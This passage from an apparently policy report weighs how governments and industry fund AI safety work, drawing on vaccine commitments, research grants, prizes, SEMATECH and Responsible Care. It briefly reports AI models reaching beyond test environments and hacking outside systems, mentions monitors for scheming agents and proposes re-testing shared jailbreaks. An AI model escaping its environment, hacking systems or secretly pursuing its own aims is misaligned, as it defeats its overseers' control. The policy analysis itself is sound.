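The network is less dependable as a source of funding. At its launch, members and their partners announced more than $11 million for research, mainly on the risks of AI-generated content. Some of the American money was to come through the foreign aid agency USAID, which the US government dismantled the following year. The network also dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and now describes its subject as measurement, evaluation and science.

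### When a forum buys research

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which founded the Frontier Model Forum, also created the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with money from three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Much like a public grant programme, the fund pays independent researchers to study the risks of advanced models and develop tests for them. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the fund has completed two rounds of grants, and the remaining money will go to narrowly defined projects on urgent problems.

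| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Total available | $12m | £27m, or about $36m |
| Grants | $4m to 12 recipients, then $5.2m to 11 | 60 projects |
| Average grant | $400,000 | £450,000, or about $600,000 |
| Applications | More than 100 in the second round | More than 800 |
| Wait between closing date and awards | About ten months in the second round | About five months |
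| Who manages it | An independent institute at first, now the Forum | AISI |

Although some of the world's richest companies back the fund, it is about a third the size of AISI's Alignment Project. OpenAI's later gift of $7.5 million to the Alignment Project was larger than either of the fund's two rounds. The fund's $9.2 million in grants leaves at most $2.8 million for future projects, before administrative costs.

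The fund wasn't faster than the public programme either. The second call for proposals closed in January 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, but the awards came in November. Part of the delay may have been bad luck, because the Meridian Institute, which managed the fund, announced in June that it was closing. The first round was quicker. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* explains that the managers invited researchers to apply instead of holding an open competition, and awards began about six months after the fund was set up. Inviting applicants saves time but makes it harder for unknown researchers to get money.

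The best-documented result is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a non-profit, wrote 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. Textbook knowledge isn't enough to answer them, so a model that does well might help a legitimate scientist or somebody trying to make a weapon. In 2025 expert virologists answered about 22 per cent correctly in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 model answered about 44 per cent correctly. Organisations outside the Forum have also used the test, including Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which published its Grok 4 model's score that year.

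A second grant paid for about 1,000 prompts that test whether models would help with bacterial weapons. At the end of 2025 the prompts were still unpublished, pending a check on whether releasing them would be dangerous. Both projects serve the whole industry, and without them each company would have needed to develop its own tests. A shared fund is a sensible way to pay for such work, as in the example of ten firms that each gain £2 million from a safety tool.

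The second round also funded work that companies tend to neglect. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a University of Toronto project on how groups of AI agents might punish bad behaviour, and another on overseeing networks of agents. Delaney and colleagues had found that companies published little on the risks of many AI systems interacting. Apollo Research received money to build monitors that detect scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues its own aims. These monitors work without looking inside the model.

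The fund's rules also protected the companies by limiting support in 2024 to research on models that a company had already deployed. The fund's corporate backers controlled the unreleased models and could have given grantees access to them, as they did for AISI. There may be good security reasons not to give a dozen outside groups such access. Still, the rule kept grantees from finding problems before release, when a company can fix them most cheaply and has the most to lose from delay.

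Independence is a bigger concern now that the Forum manages the fund itself, because an organisation supported by AI companies chooses who will write tests for those companies' models. AISI has a similar conflict, but it answers to ministers. The Forum could reduce its conflict by letting an outside panel make the final choice.

The fund also has a free-rider problem. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024 and can use the tests, but neither is listed as a supporter of the fund, though they may contribute in other ways, including through the Forum's ordinary budget. A government could require both companies to contribute through taxes.

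### Vetoes and good publicity

Each member company has one representative on the Frontier Model Forum's board, so a project that would embarrass a member needs approval from a board on which that member sits. Outsiders can't tell how often this has stopped a project, because abandoned projects leave no public record. The long wait for an information-sharing agreement might be due to one reluctant company or to the time antitrust lawyers needed.

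There is more evidence of publicity than of technical work. Four of the Forum's six directors have job titles in policy or external affairs. This suggests that the companies see the Forum partly as a way to deal with governments and the public, though it doesn't make the technical work less valuable. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in 2020 and said it had not seen the partnership change its corporate members' attitudes.

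*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives outsiders little reason to treat Forum membership as a sign of unusual openness. It scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models, including training data and effects after release, but it doesn't measure safety. The five Forum members it covers scored in the middle. IBM, which isn't a member, scored 95, and xAI scored 14.

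NIST's new consortium agreement gives members one approved description of their role, including a statement that NIST doesn't endorse their products, and forbids any other public statements about the consortium. A company therefore can't advertise its membership as a government endorsement. But NIST also asks to approve members' opinion articles before publication, which makes it harder for a member who thinks the work has stalled to say so publicly.

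### A voluntary agreement with deadlines

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in training and after release. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator should check it again. A committee of independent board members should receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems.

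The accord followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached beyond their test environments. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Another internal team might not have helped if executives were ignoring the people they already had. The board committee is the more relevant safeguard, because the internal team and the auditor can report to it without going through those executives.

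Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no legal duties and initially had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the White House's AI task force and agreed on five dates. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. SpaceX now represents xAI in the agreement.

| Deadline | Commitment | What the company can still decide |
|---|---|---|
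| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | How many people it has and whether they can delay a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who the auditor is, what it may see and when it must finish |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan for technical safety controls | How long the plan will take |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the minimum is |
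| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether the meeting takes place by then |

As of 6 December none of these dates had arrived, so the accord had produced a timetable but no audits. The last commitment, to hold the board meeting, is the weakest because a company that tries and fails to find a date will still have met it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim" to hold the meeting.

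The deadline for hiring an auditor is firmer, but the commitment specifies little about the audit. A company could meet it with a $200,000 contract for a review of its documents, or with a $5 million contract for six months of testing with full access to its models. The company also chooses and pays its own auditor, who may be lenient in order to be rehired the next year. None of the five commitments requires the company to publish the auditor's findings.

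The accord may still be worth having. An audit of how a company controls its models can catch problems that a single pre-release test would miss, and the deadlines give journalists and shareholders a date for asking questions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, sees it as keeping the US on a path of self-regulation.

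The accord does not rule out turning its measures into law later. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which began a 120-day period for advising on how the government should handle AI. The task force has also asked the president's science advisers to report on AI risks, including the control of models. The 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the companies' minimum standards are due. The task force could recommend the best of those standards as a legal minimum for every developer if it sees them in time, but it will have to draft its own if the companies keep them private.

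Until then, a company that misses a date breaks no law and loses no money. The White House could make missing a date more awkward by publishing a list on 1 January of each company's auditor, what the auditor may examine and when the audit will finish. The list would cost almost nothing, and a company with a weaker audit than its rivals would have to explain the difference.

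## What does experience in other fields show about buying and convening?

Public programmes for AI safety are only a few years old, and most have reported what they produced but not what would have happened anyway. Programmes for vaccines, clean energy, farm machinery, computer chips and chemical plants have had longer to produce results, and economists have tried to estimate how much of those results the programmes caused.

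| | What researchers measured | Kind of outcome | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumococcal vaccine commitment | Children immunised | Benefit to the public | The spread of a different vaccine |
| Operation Warp Speed | Covid-19 vaccines authorised and supplied | Product | Nothing similar enough |
| US energy research grants | Venture capital, patents and revenue | Activity and private success | Companies that narrowly missed a grant |
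| English farm machinery prizes | Contest entries and patents | Activity | The same kinds of machine in years with fewer prizes |
| SEMATECH, a chip consortium | Members' research spending | Activity | Chip companies that didn't join |
| Responsible Care, a chemical industry code | Pollution and accidents | Benefit to the public | Plants whose owners didn't join |

### Two ways of buying vaccines

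The first large advance market commitment began in 2007, when five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. The scheme covered 73 of the poorest countries. Companies received shares of the fund in proportion to how much of the 200 million doses needed each year they promised to supply. A company that promised 30 million doses a year received $225 million as an extra payment on its first sales. In return, it had to charge no more than $3.50 a dose for ten years. GSK and Pfizer each signed up for 30 million doses a year in 2010.

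By 2018 nearly half the children in these countries were getting the vaccine, a higher share than in the rest of the world. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccine had saved 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have received it without the commitment, so the estimate doesn't isolate the commitment's effect. Versions suited to poor countries were already in late trials when the donors made their pledge, so the scheme mainly tested whether a promise to buy could get companies to build factories sooner.

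To estimate the commitment's effect, Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same international body bought for the same countries at about the same time without a commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised.

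This comparison rests on a single other vaccine, rotavirus. It tracks that vaccine from 2006, but the World Health Organization didn't recommend it for children everywhere until 2009, which may explain much of the gap. Kremer and colleagues helped design the commitment, and they acknowledge that they have no valid counterfactual. Outside reviewers in *Unjournal Evals* called for further checks on the estimates.

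The commitment could have been a good purchase even if it caused only a small part of the gap. Donors had committed about $1.24 billion of the fund by the end of 2019. If the scheme was responsible for all 67 million immunisations, that is $18.50 per child, plus $10.50 for three doses. If it was responsible for only a tenth of them, the total is about $195 per child. Each immunisation saves roughly 0.19 years of healthy life, so at $195 per child, a healthy year would cost about $1,030. The World Health Organization's threshold for a "highly cost effective" treatment in these countries was $1,638.

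The same reasoning affects how hard a buyer should bargain. Some activists thought $3.50 a dose was too much, and both companies later accepted $2.90. But Kremer and colleagues calculate that offering $2 would have been a mistake if it had created even a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse, though the exact figure depends on what else the donors could have done with the savings.

Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines, combined push and pull funding. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) treats part of the programme as similar to an advance market commitment. In July 2020 the government agreed to pay Pfizer and its partner BioNTech $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, but only if regulators authorised the vaccine. The government also placed an advance order with Moderna and paid for much of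 its research. Regulators authorised both vaccines in December, seven months after the programme began.

Nobody knows how much later the vaccines would have arrived without Operation Warp Speed. Pfizer and BioNTech had started work before the programme existed, and other governments were placing their own orders. But the programme didn't need to save much time to justify its cost of roughly $18 billion. At $10 million per life, the value Jones takes from US agencies, it would have had to prevent 1,800 deaths, fewer than the number of Americans Covid-19 was killing each day in January 2021.

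A government buying AI safety work can't rely on such a margin. It may believe the stakes are just as high, but it has no count of the deaths a better monitoring tool prevented. It will usually have to judge the programme by products and activity, so it matters more whether those would have appeared without it.

### Small grants and gold medals

The US Department of Energy gives research grants to small companies under the same federal programme as the Air Force. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) compared applicants from 1995 to 2013 who narrowly won these grants with those who narrowly missed out. The later Air Force study made the same kind of comparison.

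An early-stage grant, worth $150,000 in recent years, roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), an earlier draft of the study, reported a rise from 10 to 19 per cent. At $150,000 per grant, that increase works out to about $1.7 million of public money for each additional company that attracted investors. Companies that won grants also had more patents and higher revenue, and the effects were stronger for companies short of money.

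Howell thinks the government's money helped because it paid for prototypes, and that investors are unlikely to have simply taken the government's approval as a sign of quality. A European grant scheme supports this view, since companies that received its quality stamp without money did no better afterwards. That is discouraging for a government that hopes to promote AI safety by endorsing good projects instead of paying for them.

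The larger second-stage grants did much less. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, a summary by Howell, they had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Almost 40 per cent of the first-stage winners didn't apply for the second stage, and Howell found signs that those who did were the weaker companies. A safety funder should therefore be careful about saving most of its money for second-stage awards. But a company that finds private investors can skip the second stage, while a team whose results everyone uses for free may have no other source of funding.

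Grants don't always work even at the first stage. *The causal effects of R&D grants* contrasts Howell's results with those from an Italian regional programme, where a similar method found no effect. A company can also raise venture capital without ever reducing emissions.

From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England offered prizes for better ploughs, reapers and steam engines, and tested the entries before its annual show. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) matches a century of these contests, with 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards, to British patent records.

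Between 1856 and 1872, the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a three-year cycle. This schedule determined which machines had a prize each year, so Brunt and colleagues could compare patents for the same kind of machine in years with and without a prize. Just counting patents for machines that had a prize would be misleading. The society might have offered prizes for reapers, for example, because inventors were already making progress on them.

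During the rotation, each additional medal on offer increased patents for that kind of machine by about 8 per cent. The increase was about 18 per cent for patents whose owners later paid £50 to renew them, a sign that those patents were valuable. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1 per cent. The cash covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine, but a medal was excellent advertising.

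The evidence is weaker than these numbers suggest. Brunt and colleagues found no significant effect on patents either over the whole century or from 1853 to 1880, and some of the medal results weaken once they account for the cash offered alongside. Inventors may also have held back a machine until its prize year, which would shift the timing of patents without producing more inventions. Brunt and colleagues looked for signs that inventors had merely switched from one kind of machine to another and found none.

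Unlike the agricultural society, the Royal Society of Arts at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand of its awards, finds that inventors of commercially valuable items usually patented them and ignored the prizes. A safety prize that requires winners to give their work away, as DARPA's did, may likewise fail to attract teams with something profitable to sell. This matters less if the government mainly wants work that nobody can sell.

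The farm contests also show that paying only for success requires testing, which can be expensive. In 1877 the society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of corn, tested the entries in a field and decided that none deserved it. An improved machine by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick won the next year. By then the trials cost about £2,000 a year, and the expense was a major reason the society later held fewer.

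### A consortium with compulsory dues

SEMATECH had features of both a purpose-built programme and a forum. Fourteen American chip companies formed it in 1987, when they were losing ground to Japanese rivals. Its mission was to improve how its members made chips, and it had a budget of about $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. But the members influenced what it worked on and supplied more than half of its 400 technical staff. Unlike members of most AI forums, they also owed substantial dues: 1 per cent of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million.

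*High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) examines what SEMATECH's members got from it. Members' total research spending should have risen if SEMATECH made them pay for research that would also help their rivals, and fallen if it saved them from repeating one another's work.

| Research spending as a share of sales | Before 1988 | From 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH members | 10.5% | 11.4% |
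| Other companies | 7.4% | 11.3% |

Research spending rose in both groups, but much less among members. After adjusting for differences between companies and years, Irwin and Klenow estimated that membership reduced research spending by about 1.4 per cent of sales, or $300 million a year for the members in their data. They concluded that SEMATECH mainly reduced duplication. Because companies have their own reasons to do that, Irwin and Klenow saw no case for a subsidy on those grounds. Their productivity estimates were too imprecise to be useful.

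The comparison was weak because it covered 71 companies but only six of SEMATECH's 14 members, and because it could measure members' research only relative to that of the other companies. If outsiders had increased their research to keep up with SEMATECH, the members would have appeared to cut back.

Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, reexamined the data and found further problems. Twelve of the 71 companies weren't directly involved in making chips. In one version of the analysis, a reported fall of about one percentage point should have been a hundredth of a point. Flamm and Wang corrected the errors, added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998. Their estimates still suggested that members spent somewhat less on research, but the margins of error were very large.

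They also questioned what lower spending would mean. If ten companies each spend $10 million on the same tests, a shared laboratory could run the tests once and save $90 million without losing any knowledge. The savings might pay for other research. A fall in spending therefore can't show whether SEMATECH was worth its subsidy.

What SEMATECH's members did after the subsidy ended is more informative. Federal money stopped in 1996, and the remaining members went on to pay more than they had before. They must have thought the work was worth the price, so continuing the subsidy would probably have added little. Public money may still have been necessary to get rivals to join. Three companies had already left by 1993, complaining that SEMATECH had shifted from developing ways to make advanced chips to funding equipment suppliers.

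A government could copy this for shared AI testing by matching companies' compulsory dues for five years and then stopping. If the companies kept paying, the government could spend its money elsewhere, and if they stopped, it would have to ask who had benefited from the testing. But companies would also stop paying for excellent work that mainly protected hospitals and water plants, so the experiment would suit only work that the companies use themselves.

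### A code without penalties

Responsible Care was closer to a pure forum. The American chemical industry's trade association created it in 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The association required its roughly 180 members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

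According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, this committed companies to very little. They set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check. A company could meet the requirement for continuing waste reduction by using less paper in its offices. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for failing to comply.

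King and Lenox compared participating companies with others in the industry and concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle in *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that chemical companies were becoming cleaner, but members improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole. One explanation is that companies with poor records had the most to gain from the programme's reputation. The industry replied that it had since replaced the codes and introduced outside checks for a new security programme.

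A later study with better data, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership in the programme raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside it.

In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found nearly the opposite for accidents. Each year, 1.59 per cent of members' plants had a serious accident, compared with 1.12 per cent of other plants. But members may have owned more dangerous plants, so the researchers adjusted for plant size, pollution, past inspections and other differences. They also needed a factor that made companies more likely to join without directly affecting accidents. They used the share of a company's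 toxic releases that the law already required it to control, because a company with a larger share could join at little extra cost.

With these adjustments, Responsible Care appeared to reduce accidents at members' plants by 69 per cent, from 4.3 to 1.3 per 100 plants a year. This result is far from certain, because it passes only a lenient test of statistical significance and would be wrong if companies with more of those regulated pollutants had safer or more dangerous plants for other reasons.

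Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the code might work for accidents but fail for pollution. Preventing an explosion saves the company money on repairs, insurance and lawsuits, and much of the work is getting managers to pay attention. Reducing pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and most of the benefit goes to the neighbours. The £2 million and £0.5 million cases in the free-rider example differ in the same way.

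Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* lists impartial evaluation among the features of programmes that work, along with pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation. The chemical industry made outside certification compulsory in 2005, but Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) found that members' emissions remained higher than those of other plants and that certification brought no statistically detectable change in how fast they fell. The companies hiring auditors under the White House accord might therefore need to agree on what they must achieve as well as who checks.

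### Why simple comparisons mislead

Anyone who looked only at the raw accident rates would have concluded that the safety programme caused accidents. Comparing companies inside and outside an AI forum could mislead in the same way, because companies choose whether to join. The companies building the most powerful models may have both more incidents and more reason to join, which would make a useful forum look harmful. If a forum instead attracts companies already keen on safety, it would look more effective than it is.

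Buying and convening also tend to deal with different problems. An agency usually creates a purpose-built programme for something it can describe and measure, while the problems left to a forum are often ones that nobody could write a contract for. If both arrangements solved 70 per cent of the measurable problems they took on and 20 per cent of the others, buying would tend to have the higher overall success rate because more of its problems are measurable.

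| | Measurable problems | Other problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built programme | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Forum | 20 | 80 | 30 |

The programme solves twice as many problems, although neither arrangement is better at solving any given kind of problem. The gap would look even wider in practice, because outsiders can easily count a working vaccine but might never hear that a company held back a dangerous model after a private warning.

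Forums can also look less effective than they are when they help non-members. If the Frontier Model Forum publishes a good test and every developer uses it, a comparison of members with non-members will show no effect, even though the test has made both safer. Flamm and Wang cite research on share prices suggesting that non-members of SEMATECH gained somewhat when the consortium announced technical progress.

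Counting activity doesn't solve these problems. The number of indicators shared through CISA's cyber service fell by 93 per cent, but that doesn't show whether companies and agencies suffered more attacks as a result. To find out, researchers would need to compare break-ins at participating organisations with those at similar organisations that didn't take part, which is hard because victims often keep break-ins secret.

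A comparison of participants with non-participants is fair only if something other than merit or enthusiasm decides who takes part. The size of the budget did this for the energy grants, and a three-year calendar did it for the farm prizes. A lottery would be better. Each of these methods makes it more likely that the two groups would have done equally well without the programme, so a later difference between them measures additionality.

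### A test for the Alignment Project

AISI could run a test of this kind on the Alignment Project, which funded 60 of its 101 shortlisted proposals. The teams behind the other 41 had the same help from AISI's staff, so they are the best available guide to what the funded teams would have done without the money.

AISI could follow all 101 teams and record four outcomes.

| Question | Kind of outcome | How to find out | When |
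|---|---|---|---|
| Did the project go ahead? | Activity | Ask the team what it did and who paid | After one year |
| How much work did it involve? | Activity | Count the months that researchers spent on it | After two years |
| Did it produce something others can use? | Product | Have experts judge the papers, code or tests without knowing who got a grant | After three years |
| Did anyone use it to make an AI system safer? | Closest to public benefit | Look for independent replications, and ask developers and government testers | After four years or more |

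Teams without a grant have no duty to answer questions. AISI could pay each of these teams £500 a year for their time, which would cost £20,500 a year in total, less than a thousandth of the £27 million fund. It should also publish the questions in advance, so that it can't pick the most flattering result later.

The basic calculation is simple:

Additionality = share of funded projects that succeed − share they would have achieved without the grant

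The 41 unfunded teams provide an estimate of the last term. If 90 per cent of the funded projects went ahead, and 40 per cent of the unfunded ones did so by other means, the grants would have raised the share of projects going ahead by 50 percentage points. At an average of £450,000 per grant, AISI would have paid £900,000 for each project that wouldn't otherwise have happened.

With so few projects, chance could easily distort the result. The usual margin of error, which covers the true figure about 95 per cent of the time, is:

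Margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/60 + p₂(1 − p₂)/41)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates of the funded and unfunded projects. In this example the margin is 17 points, so the true difference is probably between 33 and 67 points, and the cost per additional project between about £0.7 million and £1.4 million. That would be precise enough to be useful.

The outcome that matters most, whether developers adopt the results, would be much harder to measure. Suppose developers adopt results from nine of the funded projects and two of the unfunded ones. The difference is about 10 percentage points, but the margin of error is 11, so AISI couldn't rule out that its money had no effect. For an outcome that about half the projects achieve, the true difference would have to be around 28 points for AISI to have a good chance of detecting it.

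The estimate is also biased, because the panel chose the proposals it thought best and some of those would have done better even without a grant. Including more projects wouldn't remove this bias. If 55 per cent of the funded projects would have gone ahead without a grant, rather than 40 per cent, the grants account for only 35 percentage points and each additional project cost nearly £1.3 million.

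If the panel kept a ranked list, AISI could reduce this bias by comparing the last 12 projects it funded with the first 12 it turned down, since the size of the budget separated them more than their quality did. But with only 24 projects, it could reliably detect only a difference of nearly 60 points or more. It would be sensible to report this comparison alongside the one for all 101 projects and see whether both show a difference in the same direction.

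If a charity pays for 25 of the 41 rejected projects, the measured effect of AISI's grants will be small. This would correctly show that those projects didn't depend on AISI. But the charity would have less money for other things, and a survey of the 101 teams wouldn't cover whatever it stopped funding. Unfunded teams may also learn from the results that funded teams publish, which would make the grants look less useful than they were.

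A future round could include a lottery. With 100 shortlisted proposals and money for 60, the panel could fund the best 40, reject the weakest 20 and draw 20 winners from the 40 in between. The panel probably can't rank those 40 reliably, so the draw would barely lower quality. To detect a difference of 15 percentage points between lottery winners and losers, AISI would need about 175 proposals in each group, or nine such rounds. Several funders would therefore have to use the same questions and pool their results.

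The Frontier Model Forum could do something similar in its planned pilot with outside companies. If 20 companies want to take part, the Forum could admit ten at random and the other ten six months later. Before the second group joins, testers could try the jailbreaks that members had already shared on all 20 companies' models and count how many still worked. Twenty companies is a small sample, but testing hundreds of jailbreaks would give each company a fairly precise score. By comparing the two groups, the Forum would learn whether its warnings led companies to fix anything.

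## Which kinds of safety work suit which arrangement?

Trials like these would take years, and governments are already choosing how to pay for safety work. Until they have better evidence, they can narrow the choice by asking six questions about the work.

| Test | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Will the market soon supply it? | Wait, or pay only to get it sooner | Consider paying |
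| Would a club of firms gain enough to pay? | A forum with compulsory dues | Public money or a legal duty |
| Can the buyer describe the output in advance? | A contract or prize | A grant for an open topic |
| Can the buyer check it cheaply? | Payment for results | A grant, or public employees |
| Does it need information only AI companies hold? | A government laboratory with access, or a legal duty | Outside researchers can do it |
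| Must someone maintain it for years? | A long contract or a public service | A single grant or prize may be enough |

The questions about the market and the club come first because a yes to either means public money would mostly replace private money. The other four help decide how to pay.

The answers below are judgements, and some will change as AI improves.

| | Market soon? | Club would pay? | Describe in advance? | Cheap to check? | Needs company information? | Years of upkeep? | Best fit |
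|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing open-source software | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Payment for accepted repairs, with a forum to coordinate |
| Model evaluations | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes, before release | Yes | Government laboratory, with contractors for routine tests |
| Alignment theory | Partly | No | No | Rarely | Rarely | No | Grants |
| Interpretability tools | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Grants and small prizes |
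| Incident reporting | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Legal duty and a public office |
| Technical standards | No | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Forum with paid staff |
| Biological surveillance | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Long contract or public service |
| Means of verifying developers' claims | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Grants, then a promise to buy |

Biological surveillance is the easiest case. A health agency can order tests of 500 wastewater samples a week, with results in three days. It can check the laboratory by secretly adding harmless genetic material to a few samples. A prize would suit this work badly, because sampling has to continue and nobody would still be doing it a year after the winner was paid.

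### Two proposals for safer software

IFP's *The Launch Sequence* (2025) collects projects that its authors think the market won't supply, or won't supply fast enough. Two of the projects would secure open-source software.

| | The Great Refactor | Operation Patchlight |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | 100 million lines of important code rewritten in a safer language before 2030 | Flaws found and fixed in open-source code, and AI tools to help infrastructure operators install the fixes |
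| Proposed cost | $100m over five years | $2.4bn over three years, plus at least $1bn a year of free or cheap AI from companies |
| Proposed buyer | US agencies would pay $50m to $75m, with companies contributing 30 to 40 per cent of the total | The US government, with help from charities and companies |
| Since 2025 | Charitable grants to explore founding a non-profit | Companies have paid for smaller efforts of their own |

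Much open-source software is written in C and C++, older languages that let a faulty program read or overwrite computer memory it shouldn't touch. IFP's *The Great Refactor* (2025) cites estimates that such mistakes cause about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities in this code. It proposes using AI to translate the code into Rust, a newer language that blocks most of these mistakes before a program runs. A new non-profit would check the results and persuade people to switch.

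IFP estimates that the rewrite would save about $2 billion. It assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities at a cost of $4.8 million each, and that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000. The saving for each vulnerability in the old code would then be:

0.70 × (0.005 × $4.8m + $3,000) = $18,900

For the project to save $2 billion, the 100 million lines would have to contain about 106,000 vulnerabilities, or one in every 950 lines. That seems like a lot for widely used code. But the project would cover its $100 million cost with about 5,300, or one in every 19,000 lines, if everybody switched to the new versions. If a tenth of users switched, it would need about 53,000.

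Translating C programs into Rust is fairly easy to specify, since the new program should do whatever the old one did. A buyer can run both on the same inputs and look for differences, a method called differential fuzzing. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes an AI-assisted rewrite of giflib, a C library for GIF images. The new version ran about as fast as the old one, but the translation still needed human oversight, according to InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026).

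The market has begun to supply rewrites too. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes how GitHub moved the software behind its coding assistant to 800,000 lines of Rust, a job that would have been unaffordable before AI agents. GitHub owns that code and gets most of the benefit. A volunteer who maintains a small library used by thousands of companies has no such reason to pay for a rewrite, so a public buyer should start with libraries like that.

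A government buying software rewrites shouldn't pay by the line, because that would reward long programs and easy translations. Adoption is a better measure. ISRG's *Four Years of Momentum* (2026) reports that the group's safer version of sudo, a command that gives users administrator rights, became the default in the Ubuntu operating system in late 2025. Charitable money helped pay for that work. A government could pay half the price of a rewritten library when the library passes the tests and half when a major distributor makes it the default.

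DARPA already funds research on the translation itself through its TRACTOR programme. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* presents one of the resulting tools, which is open source. The remaining gap is applying such tools to neglected libraries and maintaining the results. In January 2026 IFP reported that the proposal's author, Herbie Bradley, had won grants from IFP and other charitable funders to explore founding the non-profit. It mentioned no federal money for the project.

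IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025) is much more expensive. It would spend $1.4 billion on finding and fixing flaws in open-source code and $1 billion on tools for the people who defend hospitals, power plants and other infrastructure. Since then, companies have paid for some of the first part:

- In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from seven technology companies.
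- Project Glasswing gave defenders $100 million in AI usage credits, according to Digital Watch's *Project Glasswing unites tech firms for AI-driven cyber defence*.
- In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, in which about 20 organisations, including AI companies and two large banks, share a team that coordinates repairs. If an important program has no active maintainer, Akrites will take on the job.

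The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has also funded eight teams to secure open-source projects, with up to $1.5 million each, according to NSF.

A club like Akrites can work because its members rely on the code they are paying to repair. But the $12.5 million is only about 4 per cent of the $300 million that IFP wanted governments and charities to spend on open-source code in 2026. When Akrites began, one member, Endor Labs, said developers had patched fewer than 5 per cent of the thousands of flaws confirmed in the preceding months.

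Hospitals aren't among the founding members. They take 491 days on average to apply critical security updates to their equipment, according to figures IFP cites. A government that adopted Operation Patchlight now should therefore spend less than IFP proposed in 2025 on finding flaws, and more on installing the fixes.

### When nobody can describe the answer

A buyer can write a full specification for a safer image library, but not for a theory that explains when AI systems will deceive people, because anyone who could specify that theory fully would already have much of it.

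In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney considers which of the main kinds of safety research would suit a prize and finds alignment a poor fit. He discusses a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving the whole problem, paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed with a high degree of certainty that someone had solved it. He doubts this is the best approach, because progress will probably come in many small steps.

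The odds of winning would also put off most teams, and the winner might wait ten years to be paid. Annual awards for the best paper would pay sooner, though judging them would take a lot of experts' time.

Part of alignment theory might still suit a prize, because a computer can check a formal proof. A government could first give researchers grants to turn a vague worry about deception into an exact conjecture, then offer £100,000 for a proof or a counterexample.

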